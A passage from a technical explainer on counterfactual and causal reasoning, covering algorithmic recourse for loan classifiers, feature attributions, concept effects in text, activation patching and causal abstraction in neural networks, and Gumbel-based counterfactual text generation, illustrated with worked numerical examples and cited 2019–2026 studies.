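| With spending held at 0.5, what income would the classifier have accepted? | 1.5 |
| What share of people would qualify if everyone had an income of 2? | 50% |
| Would this applicant have qualified with an income of 2? | yes |

The second answer is 50% because people with an income of 2 spend 1 on average, and half of them spend more. The third answer uses the applicant's own record. The applicant's spending is exactly average for their income, so U2 is 0. Another applicant with the same income who spends 1.5 has a U2 of 1 and would need an income of 4.

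### Features that the advice will change

Advice can also be wrong when the causal model is right, if the calculation uses the applicant's current features in the wrong way. Plečko and colleagues demonstrate this with four yes/no features. They don't name them, but we can suppose that a lender approves anyone who has at least three of the following:

Job ← U1

Home ← U2

Reference ← 1 if job = 1 and U3 = 1, otherwise 0

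Security ← 1 if home = 1 or U4 = 1, otherwise 0

Each background factor has two equally likely values. Only people with a job can have an employer's reference, and half of them do. All homeowners can offer security for the loan, and so can half of everyone else.

An applicant has none of the four, and the lender advises them to find a job and arrange security. They still won't own a home, so approval depends on whether they also get a reference. An analyst might try to describe the applicant by adding their other features to the interventional query:

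P(approved | do(job = 1, security = 1), home = 0, reference = 0) = 0

This describes people who have a job but still can't get a reference. They have only two of the four features, so the lender never approves them.

In the counterfactual query, the missing reference dates from when the applicant had no job. Nobody without a job has a reference, so the missing reference is no evidence about U3. Once the applicant has a job, they have a 1/2 chance of a reference and therefore of approval.

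An interventional query can also give 1/2 here if the analyst conditions on the applicant's lack of a home, which the advice does not affect, and leaves out the reference, which the advice changes. The same approach would fail in the loan example. The advice there changes spending, but spending also carries information about the applicant's habits, so leaving it out would give the 50% average instead of the applicant's own answer.

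### Two models that disagree about the advice

Both calculations rely on known equations, and without them the pairing problem returns. Plečko and colleagues construct two models that give the same observational and experimental results, but one preserves people's ranks and the other reverses them. An applicant can take an action (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and the classifier accepts applicants whose score W is at least 1. U follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

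| | Score without the action | Score with the action |
|---|---|---|
| First model | U | 1 + U |
| Second model | U | 1 - U |

Because the bell curve is symmetric, 1 + U and 1 - U have the same distribution. In both models, the classifier accepts 16% of people if nobody takes the action and 50% if everyone does. But for an applicant who scored 0.5 without the action, taking it would have raised the score to 1.5 in the first model and left it at 0.5 in the second. Knowing the classifier's exact rule does not help, because the uncertainty is about how the action affects the score.

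Whom the lender should advise also depends on the model. The action works for refused applicants who scored at least 0 in the first model (about 41% of those refused), and for those who scored 0 or less in the second (about 59%). A lender that chose the wrong model would therefore advise exactly the applicants whom the action does not help.

### Advice that people follow later

A counterfactual keeps every background factor the same, but people follow advice after the decision, when some of those factors have changed. Plečko and colleagues use a student's exam as an example:

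Score ← X + 2U1 - U2 + U3

X is 1 if the student attends office hours, where teaching assistants help with the material. U1 is ability, U2 is stress and U3 is sleep, all independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pass mark is 1.

Suppose a student who did not attend office hours scored -1. With office hours, the score at the same sitting would have been 0, which is still a fail. At a new sitting, ability stays the same, but stress and sleep take new values. The calculation has three steps:

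1. The student's background total, 2U1 - U2 + U3, was -1. Its variance across students is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and ability accounts for 4 of the 6.
2. On average, two thirds of the shortfall carries over. The new background total therefore has mean -2/3, with variance 6 - 4²/6 = 10/3.
3. Office hours add 1, so the new score has mean 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.83. The chance that it reaches 1 is about 0.36.

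| | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| This student, same sitting, with office hours | 0% |
| This student, new sitting, without office hours | 18% |
| This student, new sitting, with office hours | 36% |
| Any student, with office hours | 50% |

The counterfactual answer underestimates the student's chance of passing the resit because it is calculated with the same bad luck as the first sitting. The population figure is too high, since it leaves out the evidence about ability in the first score. The second row also shows why a pass at the resit is weak evidence that the advice worked, as about half of the students with this record who attend office hours and then pass would have passed that sitting anyway.

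Conditions may also change for everyone at resits. If average stress were one unit higher and average sleep one unit lower, this student's chance with office hours would be only about 7%.

If a model has a separate set of variables for each sitting, the question about the resit is interventional, because the first score comes before the new choice about office hours. A university could answer it by randomly assigning office hours to students who scored about -1 and counting how many pass the resit. Without data from second attempts, the university has to assume how much carries over from one sitting to the next.

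### Estimating how much carries over

Plečko and colleagues first consider a lender that has records of first applications only. They assume post-recourse stability, meaning that lasting background factors stay the same and temporary ones take new values from the same distribution as before. The assumption would fail if people did better on a second test because they had practised. If it holds and there is no hidden confounding, the lender can learn from the records how each feature will be distributed once its causes have changed, but not how closely an applicant's new position in that distribution will follow the old one.

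The method links a person's ranks on the two occasions with a model called Frank's copula. The strength of the link depends on one number, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of people who keep their order minus the share who swap places. A τ of 1 means everyone keeps their rank, and 0 means the old rank is no guide to the new one. In the exam model, τ is about 0.46, so about 73% of pairs of students would come in the same order at both sittings if they all made the same choice about office hours.

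For each feature that the advice affects, a program finds the applicant's rank among people with the same values for that feature's causes. It then draws a new rank at random, which tends to be close to the old one if τ is high, and converts it into a feature value using the new values of the causes. It repeats this many times and counts how often the classifier accepts the result.

Plečko and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. For refused applicants with large balances relative to their credit limits and a history of late payments, they simulated an improvement in both. The predicted results spread out more as τ fell from 1 to 0.7, so the estimated chance of approval depended on τ, which could not be determined from the records. They recommend repeating the calculation with several values of τ.

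Researchers can estimate τ and test the copula using data on the same people before and after they follow advice. In simulations based on the credit data, each with 500 people who had applied twice, the test gave no sign of a problem when Frank's copula was correct. It usually detected that the copula was wrong when every applicant's rank rose on the second attempt. In that case, a method that learned directly from the paired records, without a copula, gave the most accurate predictions, and the copula method did worse than one that ignored the applicant's first result.

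Such data exist only for people who were refused at first, and the methods account for this. They also account for differences in who follows the advice, unless those differences depend on something the lender has not recorded, such as motivation.

### Uncertain graphs and advice that invites gaming

The lender may not know which features affect which. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a mortgage example in which the lender cannot tell from the data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each causal graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt is slightly harder but works under both.

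Sometimes no action works under every graph. If an applicant can change only their savings and the classifier uses only debt, advice to change savings is useless if debt affects savings and not the other way round. Li and colleagues therefore also allow advice that works under only a specified share of the possible graphs. In a simulation with 20 variables and 1,000 applicants, requiring success under every graph produced advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. A looser requirement produced advice for 436 people, but the advice worked for 184.

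Li and colleagues fit an additive-noise model to each graph, so their method accounts for uncertainty about the direction of the arrows but assumes an answer to the pairing problem.

Even advice that reverses the decision may not improve the outcome the classifier is meant to predict. An applicant might, for example, move a debt to an account that the bank cannot see, which would raise their credit score without making them more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) models what happens when many people respond this way. The classifier becomes less accurate, the bank retrains it, and the advice stops working. In the paper's experiments with real and partly simulated credit data, classifiers that accounted for causal responses gave people less incentive to manipulate features that do not affect repayment.

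### What feature attributions measure

Some explanations give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction instead of recommending a change. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method starts with the average prediction, reveals the person's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. A feature's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders.

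The result depends on what the method does with the features it has not yet revealed. In the loan example, the refused applicant had a gap of 0.5 between income and spending, compared with a population average of 0. With α = 0.5, three common versions divide this difference as follows:

| Version | Treatment of unrevealed features | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | drawn from the whole population | +1.00 | -0.50 |
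| Conditional | drawn from people who share the revealed features | +0.65 | -0.15 |
| Causal | respond as they would if someone set the revealed features | +0.75 | -0.25 |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version. They describe an algorithm that outputs its first input and ignores its second. If the two inputs are always equal, the conditional version still divides the credit equally between them, whereas the marginal version gives it all to the first.

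Janzing and colleagues show that the marginal version answers an interventional query about the algorithm's inputs, because it sets some of them and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. It therefore requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another. The conditional version answers an observational query. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that supporters of the conditional version object that the marginal version tests the algorithm on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. The paper recommends that anyone who reports Shapley values state which version they used.

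*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduced the version in the last row of the table, which intervenes on the real features and lets the effects spread to other features. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), this version explains a model's prediction, while a related method called do-Shapley explains the real outcome, such as whether the person repays. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets of features to intervene on. But Witter, Parafita and colleagues prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) that if the graph and data determine the effect of intervening on each feature alone, they determine all the do-Shapley values.

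These causal versions still answer interventional questions, because they set features to one person's values but average over everyone's background factors. For instance, setting income to 1 gives an average gap of 0.5. The calculation uses this figure for both the applicant who spends 0.5 and the one who spends 1.5, although the second applicant's gap is -0.5.

The attributions also do not show what an applicant should do. The values for income in the table range from 0.65 to 1.00, but none of them is an estimate of how much income has to rise. A feature can have a large share of the credit because it is a proxy for something else, and *CAS* (2026) warns that such a feature may not be a cause anyone can act on.

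### The effect of a concept in a text

For a text classifier, the features of interest are often concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food. We can run the classifier on two versions of a review and compare the results, but we first need to know what the reviewer would have written if the food had been different.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, asked people to write these alternative versions. People edited 2,299 real restaurant reviews to change the food, service, noise or ambiance while keeping everything else the same, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The difference between a classifier's outputs for an original and its edited version estimates the effect of the edited concept in that one review. This effect is counterfactual because its definition holds the reviewer's background situation fixed. Averaging the differences over many reviews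 estimates an interventional quantity, the effect of the concept on the classifier in general.

Abraham and colleagues used the individual effects to test methods meant to explain classifiers. Most did not beat a simple baseline, which replaced the edited review with another reviewer's text with the same rating for each aspect.

The edits are people's guesses about what the original reviewer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing by generating the texts from a known structural causal model. The causal model determines the concepts, and a language model turns them into a CV, a description of symptoms or an account of a workplace. To produce a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, let the change affect any concepts that depend on it, and generate the text again with the same background factors, including the template and the writer's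 persona. They also remove random variation from the language model's output. The result is exactly what the causal model would have produced, but it does not show what a real applicant would have written.

CEBaB's editors held the other aspects of the meal fixed, whereas LIBERTy includes effects that pass through other concepts, so the two benchmarks can give different effects for the same concept. Toker and colleagues found that some language models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic concepts, possibly because of their post-training.

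### Changing the past instead of the mechanism

A refused applicant might also ask what would have been different about them if they had been accepted. An intervention cannot answer this question, because setting the decision to "accept" would override the classifier and leave the applicant's income and spending unchanged.

A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the mechanisms and changes the background factors. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates how this differs from an intervention with a factory where one signal stops two production lines. Suppose both lines have stopped, and we ask whether line B would have kept running if line A had. If someone had intervened on line A alone to keep it running, the signal would still have stopped line B. On the backtracking reading, line A could have kept running only if there had been no signal, so line B would have kept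 running too.

In the loan example, the applicant's background factors were U1 = 1 for income and U2 = 0 for spending habits. Several alternative histories would have led to a loan:

| What was different | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Income only | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Spending habits only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, with the smallest overall change | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The last row minimises the straight-line distance between the old and new background factors. If we thought spending habits were much harder to change than income, the closest history would be near the first row. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore make the measure of closeness explicit in the model and calculate a probability for each history. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) applies this approach to causal models built from neural networks. Liu and colleagues extend it to cases where the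 evidence fits several settings of the background factors, by moving the whole distribution over those settings as little as possible, but their answers still depend on how they measure distance.

People use both readings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event than about its effects. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) connects the two readings by showing that holding enough variables fixed rules out backtracking.

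Backtracking suits diagnosis better than advice. Suppose two features in a credit file, X and Y, always have the same value. X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or a background factor may cause both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that all three models give the same backtracking answers: if X had been different, Y would have been different too. But an applicant who changes X will change Y only if X causes Y.

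## Explaining what happens inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. To find out why a network produced a particular output, researchers can run it repeatedly on the same input and change values inside it. A lender cannot rerun a refused applicant's year in the same way to see what would have happened if it had approved the loan.

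### Patching and ablation on one prompt

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer of a language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. Activation patching replaces an activation during a run, usually with its value from a run on another prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". A simple version has four steps:

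1. Run the network on the Paris prompt and record the output.
2. Run it on the Rome prompt and save the activation at one place, such as the word "Rome" in layer 10.
3. Run the Paris prompt again, but insert the saved activation at the word "Paris" in layer 10. The network computes everything after that point from the new value.
4. Compare the two outputs for the Paris prompt.

Suppose the logit for "France" is 4 higher than the logit for "Italy" in the first run and 2 lower in the patched run. Then the patch lowered the difference by 6 and changed the answer.

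Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. Researchers set the activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on an unrelated text. The size of the change depends on which value they use. If a neuron's activation is usually close to 5, setting it to zero is a drastic change, while setting it to its average barely changes it.

Researchers usually repeat the procedure on many prompts and report an average. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, study how language models answer multiple-choice questions. They start from a corrupted prompt, in which they have swapped the correct answer or its letter for another, and patch in activations from the original, clean prompt. Their score uses the logit of the answer that is correct for the clean prompt:

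score = (patched logit - corrupted logit) / (clean logit - corrupted logit)

If this logit is 10 in the clean run, 2 in the corrupted run and 6 in the patched run, the score is 0.5, meaning the patch restored half of the difference.

### What the average hides

Suppose that a network answers five of ten questions correctly, and a researcher tries two patches:

| Answer without the patch | Answer with the patch | Questions, first patch | Questions, second patch |
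|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 0 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 5 |
| right | wrong | 0 | 5 |
| right | right | 5 | 0 |

The network still gets five answers right with either patch, so both patches have an average effect of zero. But the first patch changes no answers, while the second changes all of them. The two patches correspond to models A and B from the earlier medical example, with a patch in place of the treatment and a right answer in place of recovery.

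The researcher can fill in the last two columns by counting, because each question went through the network both with and without the patch. Someone who reads only the averages is in the same position as a doctor with trial results. If a paper reports that accuracy fell from 80% to 60% after an ablation, the ablation may have spoiled anywhere from 20% to 40% of the answers and corrected up to 20%. Reporting all four counts would remove the uncertainty without requiring any more runs.

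### The case against "counterfactual" claims

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often claim more than their methods support. It sorts the methods by Pearl's causal hierarchy and places probing at the lowest level. Probing means training a simple classifier to predict some property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows an association, but the network may not use the information the probe finds. For example, probes can read parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT with more than 97% accuracy. Yet when other researchers removed the information such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed.

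Patching and ablation provide interventional evidence, in Joshi and colleagues' view. They illustrate the levels with a language model that refuses some harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often it refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. |
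| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that it answered, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run. |

None of these results shows that the layer is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the same change would work on a new kind of prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

Joshi and colleagues' second example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what the model would have output if its layer 5 activations had been those from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". They say that answering it requires abduction, action and prediction. In their view, ordinary patching carries out only the action, inserting the Colosseum activations, because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps require. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are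 interventional results described in counterfactual language.

### How often wording exceeds the evidence

Joshi and colleagues measured the problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the level of evidence that each claim's method can provide with the level that its wording implies. The wording implied a higher level in 53.5% of the claims they could score (95% interval 44% to 63%). Most of these claims were one level too high, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. About an eighth of all scored claims were two levels too high, for example when a paper concluded from a probing result that a model "encodes" something.

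The figure depends heavily on how such phrases are read. Joshi and colleagues counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit would work, although it may only mean the circuit the researchers found. They also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". When they stopped counting gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the share fell to 47%. They are inconsistent about "encodes", which they class as counterfactual language in the pilot study, while their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

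Language models also did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main labels under human oversight, and then seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, labelled the same claims separately. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the seven models scored 0.66 for the level of the method but only 0.56 for the level of the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set 0.6 as their threshold for substantial agreement. Individual models found gaps in between 34% and 66% of claims. Claude Opus 4.5 found them in only 42% when it worked from a single fixed prompt.

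The papers were also not a random sample, so the study is reasonable evidence that strong causal wording is common in the field, but not a precise estimate of how common. Joshi and colleagues add that the study measures how a reader could interpret the claims, not whether the findings are wrong.

### Why a patch on one prompt can be a counterfactual

The argument that patching lacks a structural model has an obvious reply, which is that the network is one. Its activations are the variables, its weights fix the equations, and its input plays the part of the background factors. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, describes simple layered networks in exactly this way. Once we know the input, a single pass through the network is deterministic. (Generated text usually adds random sampling, which the next section takes up.)

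A very small network shows how this affects the three steps. It has two inputs, X1 and X2, and three equations:

A ← X1

B ← X2

Y ← A + B

In one run, X1 is 2 and X2 is 3, so Y is 5. Abduction is trivial here because the researcher recorded the inputs. It would be difficult only if the researcher had kept the output and lost the inputs, because many pairs of numbers add up to 5. If A had been 0 in this run, Y would have been 0 + 3 = 3. This is the counterfactual answer, and patching A to 0 on the same input produces exactly that value. The interventional answer is the average of Y over all inputs with A set to 0, which is 1 if X2 averages 1.

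Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a complicated one, supports this view. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat networks as deterministic causal models and leave probability out. They write that, in an obvious sense, "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a network. They contrast networks with brains, economies and the weather because researchers can measure and change every small part of a network with perfect precision. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), calls the result of such a change on a given input the "counterfactual output value".

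The reply succeeds for a single recorded run, and Joshi and colleagues partly accept this. Their pilot study classes patching on one prompt as counterfactual, and they leave open when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their criticism still applies to probes, and to anyone who uses an average over prompts to say what would have happened on one of them.

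An exact counterfactual can also be uninformative, as the Eiffel Tower example shows. In Joshi and colleagues' notation, each layer depends only on the layer before it. If a researcher replaces the whole of layer 5, every later layer must match the Colosseum run, so the model must give the same answer as in that run. Replacing all of layer 4 or layer 6 would have the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show where the network processes locations. To learn that, the researcher has to replace only part of a layer, such as the activations at one word.

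### Concepts that are not single variables

Counterfactual questions about a neural network are usually about concepts rather than individual activations. For example, someone might ask what a model would have done if it had not represented the user as a child, or had not recognised a request as harmful. To answer by patching activations, a researcher must first decide which ones correspond to the concept.

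Causal abstraction is a way to test such a decision. The researcher writes a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task and matches each variable in the model to some of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, the researcher then runs the network on one input, the base, with the chosen activations set to the values they take on another input, the source. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same operation to train networks to follow a chosen causal model.

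Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that certain neurons hold the sum of the first two. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 7. If the researcher is right, patching these neurons replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the neurons actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, the patch replaces 2 + 3 with 5 + 7, and the output is 1 + 12 = 13. Both kinds of network give the correct sum on every ordinary input, so only the patch distinguishes them. One mismatch refutes an exact match between the simple model and the network. Geiger and colleagues measure approximate matches by the share of interchange interventions on which the two agree.

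A concept can also be spread over several neurons that serve other purposes. For example, two neurons might have activations C + D and C - D, where C and D are the values of two concepts. When C is 2 and D is 1, the activations are 3 and 1. Setting the first neuron to zero leaves activations of 0 and 1, which correspond to C = 0.5 and D = -0.5, so neither concept is removed. To remove C alone, a researcher would have to set the neurons to 1 and -1, which requires knowing how they combine the two concepts.

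Researchers can search for such combinations, but a successful patch does not prove that they have found the right one. In *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu describe a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues. Patching along the direction that seemed to represent a feature had the expected effect on behaviour, but so did activating another direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu also cite work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. About a third of the features that a larger autoencoder found were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If two methods divide the activations differently, "without this feature" can mean two patches with different outputs. Each output would be exact, but neither would be the only answer about the concept.

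### States that no input produces

Some patches put a network into a state it would never reach by itself. In an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average over many inputs is the centre of the circle, so replacing both activations with their averages creates a combination that no input produces. Setting activations to zero can do the same.

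The network's equations still correctly give the output that would have occurred if someone had set those values. But that output may reveal little about how the network normally works. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers. It cites *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) as evidence that a non-trivial share of large patching effects arise because the patch activates circuits the network never uses on ordinary inputs. The library therefore records the usual range of each component's activations and flags patched values far outside it. It treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in the network's output. This is a rule of thumb, since an unusual value can have a large effect for legitimate reasons.

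Bleher avoids impossible states by changing the input until the chosen neurons become less active, then letting the unchanged network compute everything else. Bleher describes this as abduction, action and prediction, but in the previous section's terms it is a backtracking counterfactual. It measures how the rest of the network would have differed if the input had made these neurons less active, whereas a patch measures what the neurons themselves contribute. Under Bleher's method, two neurons that respond to the same feature of the input will become less active together even if neither affects the other.

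The method recovered the intended pathways in two small networks that Bleher designed by hand to classify points on a plane. But networks with random weights produced structures of about the same size as trained networks did, so the size of a structure does not show that the network learned it.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

Redundancy makes it hard to conclude that a component played no part just because the output would have been the same without it. Suppose two components, A and B, can each be active (1) or inactive (0). In an OR network, the output Y is 1 if at least one is active, while in an AND network, Y is 1 only if both are.

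| State of the components | Y in the OR network | Y in the AND network |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove B only | 1 | 0 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Start with both inactive, then activate A | 1 | 0 |
| Start with both inactive, then activate B | 1 | 0 |

In the OR network, removing either component alone has no effect, so removing one at a time would miss both, while activating one at a time reveals them. In the AND network, only removal reveals the components. Aaron Mueller therefore recommends both tests in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). Chen reports in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) that standard methods often detect OR gates only partly, and that combining the two tests can identify all the gates.

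A backup component is harder to handle. Suppose B becomes active only when A is inactive. In an ordinary run, A produces the output and B does nothing. If a researcher removes A, B takes over and the output stays the same. Removing B alone also changes nothing. The researcher can reveal A's role by removing A while holding B at its original value of 0, which makes the output 0. The backup corresponds to Billy's rock in the earlier example of the broken bottle. Mueller says simple ablations would still find the main component in such cases, but this holds only if the backup does not fully compensate.

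Researchers have found backup components in language models, but in 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of two components in a large language model being active together and fully redundant. More often, each component adds something to the output, so removing one has a measurable effect.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can show that a component is sufficient to change an output but not that it is necessary. For a recorded run, we can test necessity directly by removing the component and checking whether the output changes. Repeating this test over many runs gives the probability of necessity, which a medical trial can usually only bound. Suppose the OR network produces Y = 1 on 80 prompts where A is active, and B is also active on 60 of them. Removing A changes the output on the other 20, so the probability of necessity is 20/80, or 25%.

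We cannot easily show that no other set of components could produce the behaviour, because even 100 components give 4,950 pairs to test and more than 10^30 possible sets.

A component can also matter to an intermediate step without affecting the final output in the test. Mueller examined Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found an internal feature that helps predict the next number, but its diagram did not show what produced that feature. Mueller measured effects on the feature instead of on the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features that respond to individual numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences.

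### Interactions that single patches miss

Even when removal and activation both work, the size of a component's effect may depend on the state of the others. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine which interactions a researcher can miss by patching one place at a time. Suppose that component A feeds component B, and that b = 2a, where a and b are their activations. In the original run a = 1 and b = 2. Two explanations of the output are:

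First: Y = a + b

Second: Y = a + b + (a - 1)(b - 2a)

| Patch | a | b | Y, first explanation | Y, second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only, B recomputes | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B only | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The extra term is zero whenever a keeps its original value or b follows from a. Patching A alone or B alone therefore gives the same results under both explanations, whatever values the researcher inserts, but patching both can distinguish them. Raising b from 2 to 5 adds 3 to the output under the first explanation, whether a is 1 or 3. Under the second, it adds 3 when a is 1 and 9 when a is 3. A researcher who measured the effect of B once and reused the figure after changing A could be badly wrong.

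For linear connections like this one, Kadu and colleagues prove that single patches cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a standard family of possible explanations (polynomials up to degree 3) when there are two components, and 71.4% when there are five. If B instead depends on A through a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares, single patches can in principle detect every interaction of this polynomial form.

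Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs on real networks, using GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. Single patches could always distinguish the explanations in principle, but the evidence they gave was weak. In 171 runs, the interaction that the connection predicted was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when the researchers patched both places.

Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether a measured effect still holds after another part of the model changes. They used a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that helps the model work out which person in a sentence should receive something. They measured the effect of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, before and after changing another head that feeds it. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, and a replication on 24 new prompts also met the criteria they had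 set in advance. The single measurement was a good guide in this case, but they still call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### From one prompt to a general mechanism

A patch gives an exact answer for the prompt on which a researcher runs it. If the same patch changes the model's answer on all 50 prompts drawn at random from a larger collection, it could still fail on up to about 6% of that collection, at the 95% confidence level. The test sets no limit on the failure rate for prompts of a different kind. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and circuits found on one set of prompts that proved unreliable on another. Determinism does not help, because a new prompt is a new case with different background factors.

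Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions that take them from a measured effect to a claim about a mechanism. For patching, they list three:

- The components in the proposed circuit account for all the pathways that produce the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- The measured quantity, such as a difference between two logits, captures the behaviour of interest.

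Under one proposal, a paper should state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, it should test the assumption, analyze what happens if it fails, or state what finding would count against it. The paper should also explain how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

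Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers that one coder audited. Five papers treated a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as if it established the causal claim, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a larger audit of 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles, so this audit cannot show what the main texts contain.

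The proposal would require little of someone who reports a single run. They can say "With this patch, the model would have completed the Paris prompt with 'Italy'" without any of the three assumptions, because the patched run is the evidence. They would need all three to say "This is the component that the model uses to recall capitals", and that claim also has to hold for countries that nobody tested.

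## Explaining outputs that depend on random sampling or random training

Patching a network shows exactly what probabilities it would have given each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most systems then pick the token at random, according to those probabilities. The network does not determine how chance makes the pick, so the pairing problem returns when we ask what text a model would have written. (It does not arise if the system always picks the most probable token.)

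### One token, three answers

Suppose a model can write only A or B next. It gives A a probability of 0.6 and writes A. A researcher then lowers the probability of A to 0.5 by changing the model or its prompt. Would the changed model have written A on this occasion?

Running the changed model gives a fresh draw from the interventional distribution, in which A has probability 0.5. The counterfactual answer depends on the sampler, the part of the program that turns random numbers into tokens. A simple sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the tokens in a fixed order. If A comes first, the original model writes A exactly when u is below 0.6. Since it wrote A, u must have been below 0.6.

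| Sampling after the change | When it gives A | Chance of A, given that the original token was A |
|---|---|---|
| Same number, same order | u below 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |
| New number | new u below 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Same number, reversed order | u above 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 |

Under all three rules, the changed model writes A half the time, so we could not tell which rule is right from any amount of text from the two models. The figures 0.17 and 0.83 are also the lowest and highest answers consistent with the two probabilities.

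### The Gumbel-max mechanism

To get a single answer, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, treat a language model as a structural causal model with a particular sampler. The sampler adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token t with the largest logit(t) + U(t)

The noise values U(t) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve often used to model the largest value in a sample. With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. Once U is fixed, the whole text is determined.

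In the two-token example, we can use the log probabilities as logits: -0.51 for A and -0.92 for B before the change, and -0.69 for both after it. Suppose the noise was 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B. The totals were then -0.21 and -0.42, so the model wrote A. After the change, the totals are -0.39 and -0.19, so it would have written B. The token changes from A to B when B's noise exceeds A's by less than 0.41, which happens in a sixth of the cases where the original token was A. The mechanism therefore gives a probability of 0.83 that the token would still have been A, the same as in the first row of the table.

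Usually nobody has recorded the noise behind a text. Ravfogel and colleagues infer it with a method called hindsight sampling, which carries out abduction one token at a time:

1. Draw a total for the token that the model wrote, from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. This is the distribution of the winning total. ("Centred" here refers to the peak of the curve.)
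2. Draw a total for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution centred on that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
3. Subtract the original logits from the totals to get the noise.

The changed model then generates its own text, adding this noise to its own logits at each position. If its text is longer than the original, it uses fresh noise for the extra tokens. Many noise values could have produced the original text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactual texts. The frequency of each counterfactual text estimates its probability under this mechanism.

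### Why choose this mechanism?

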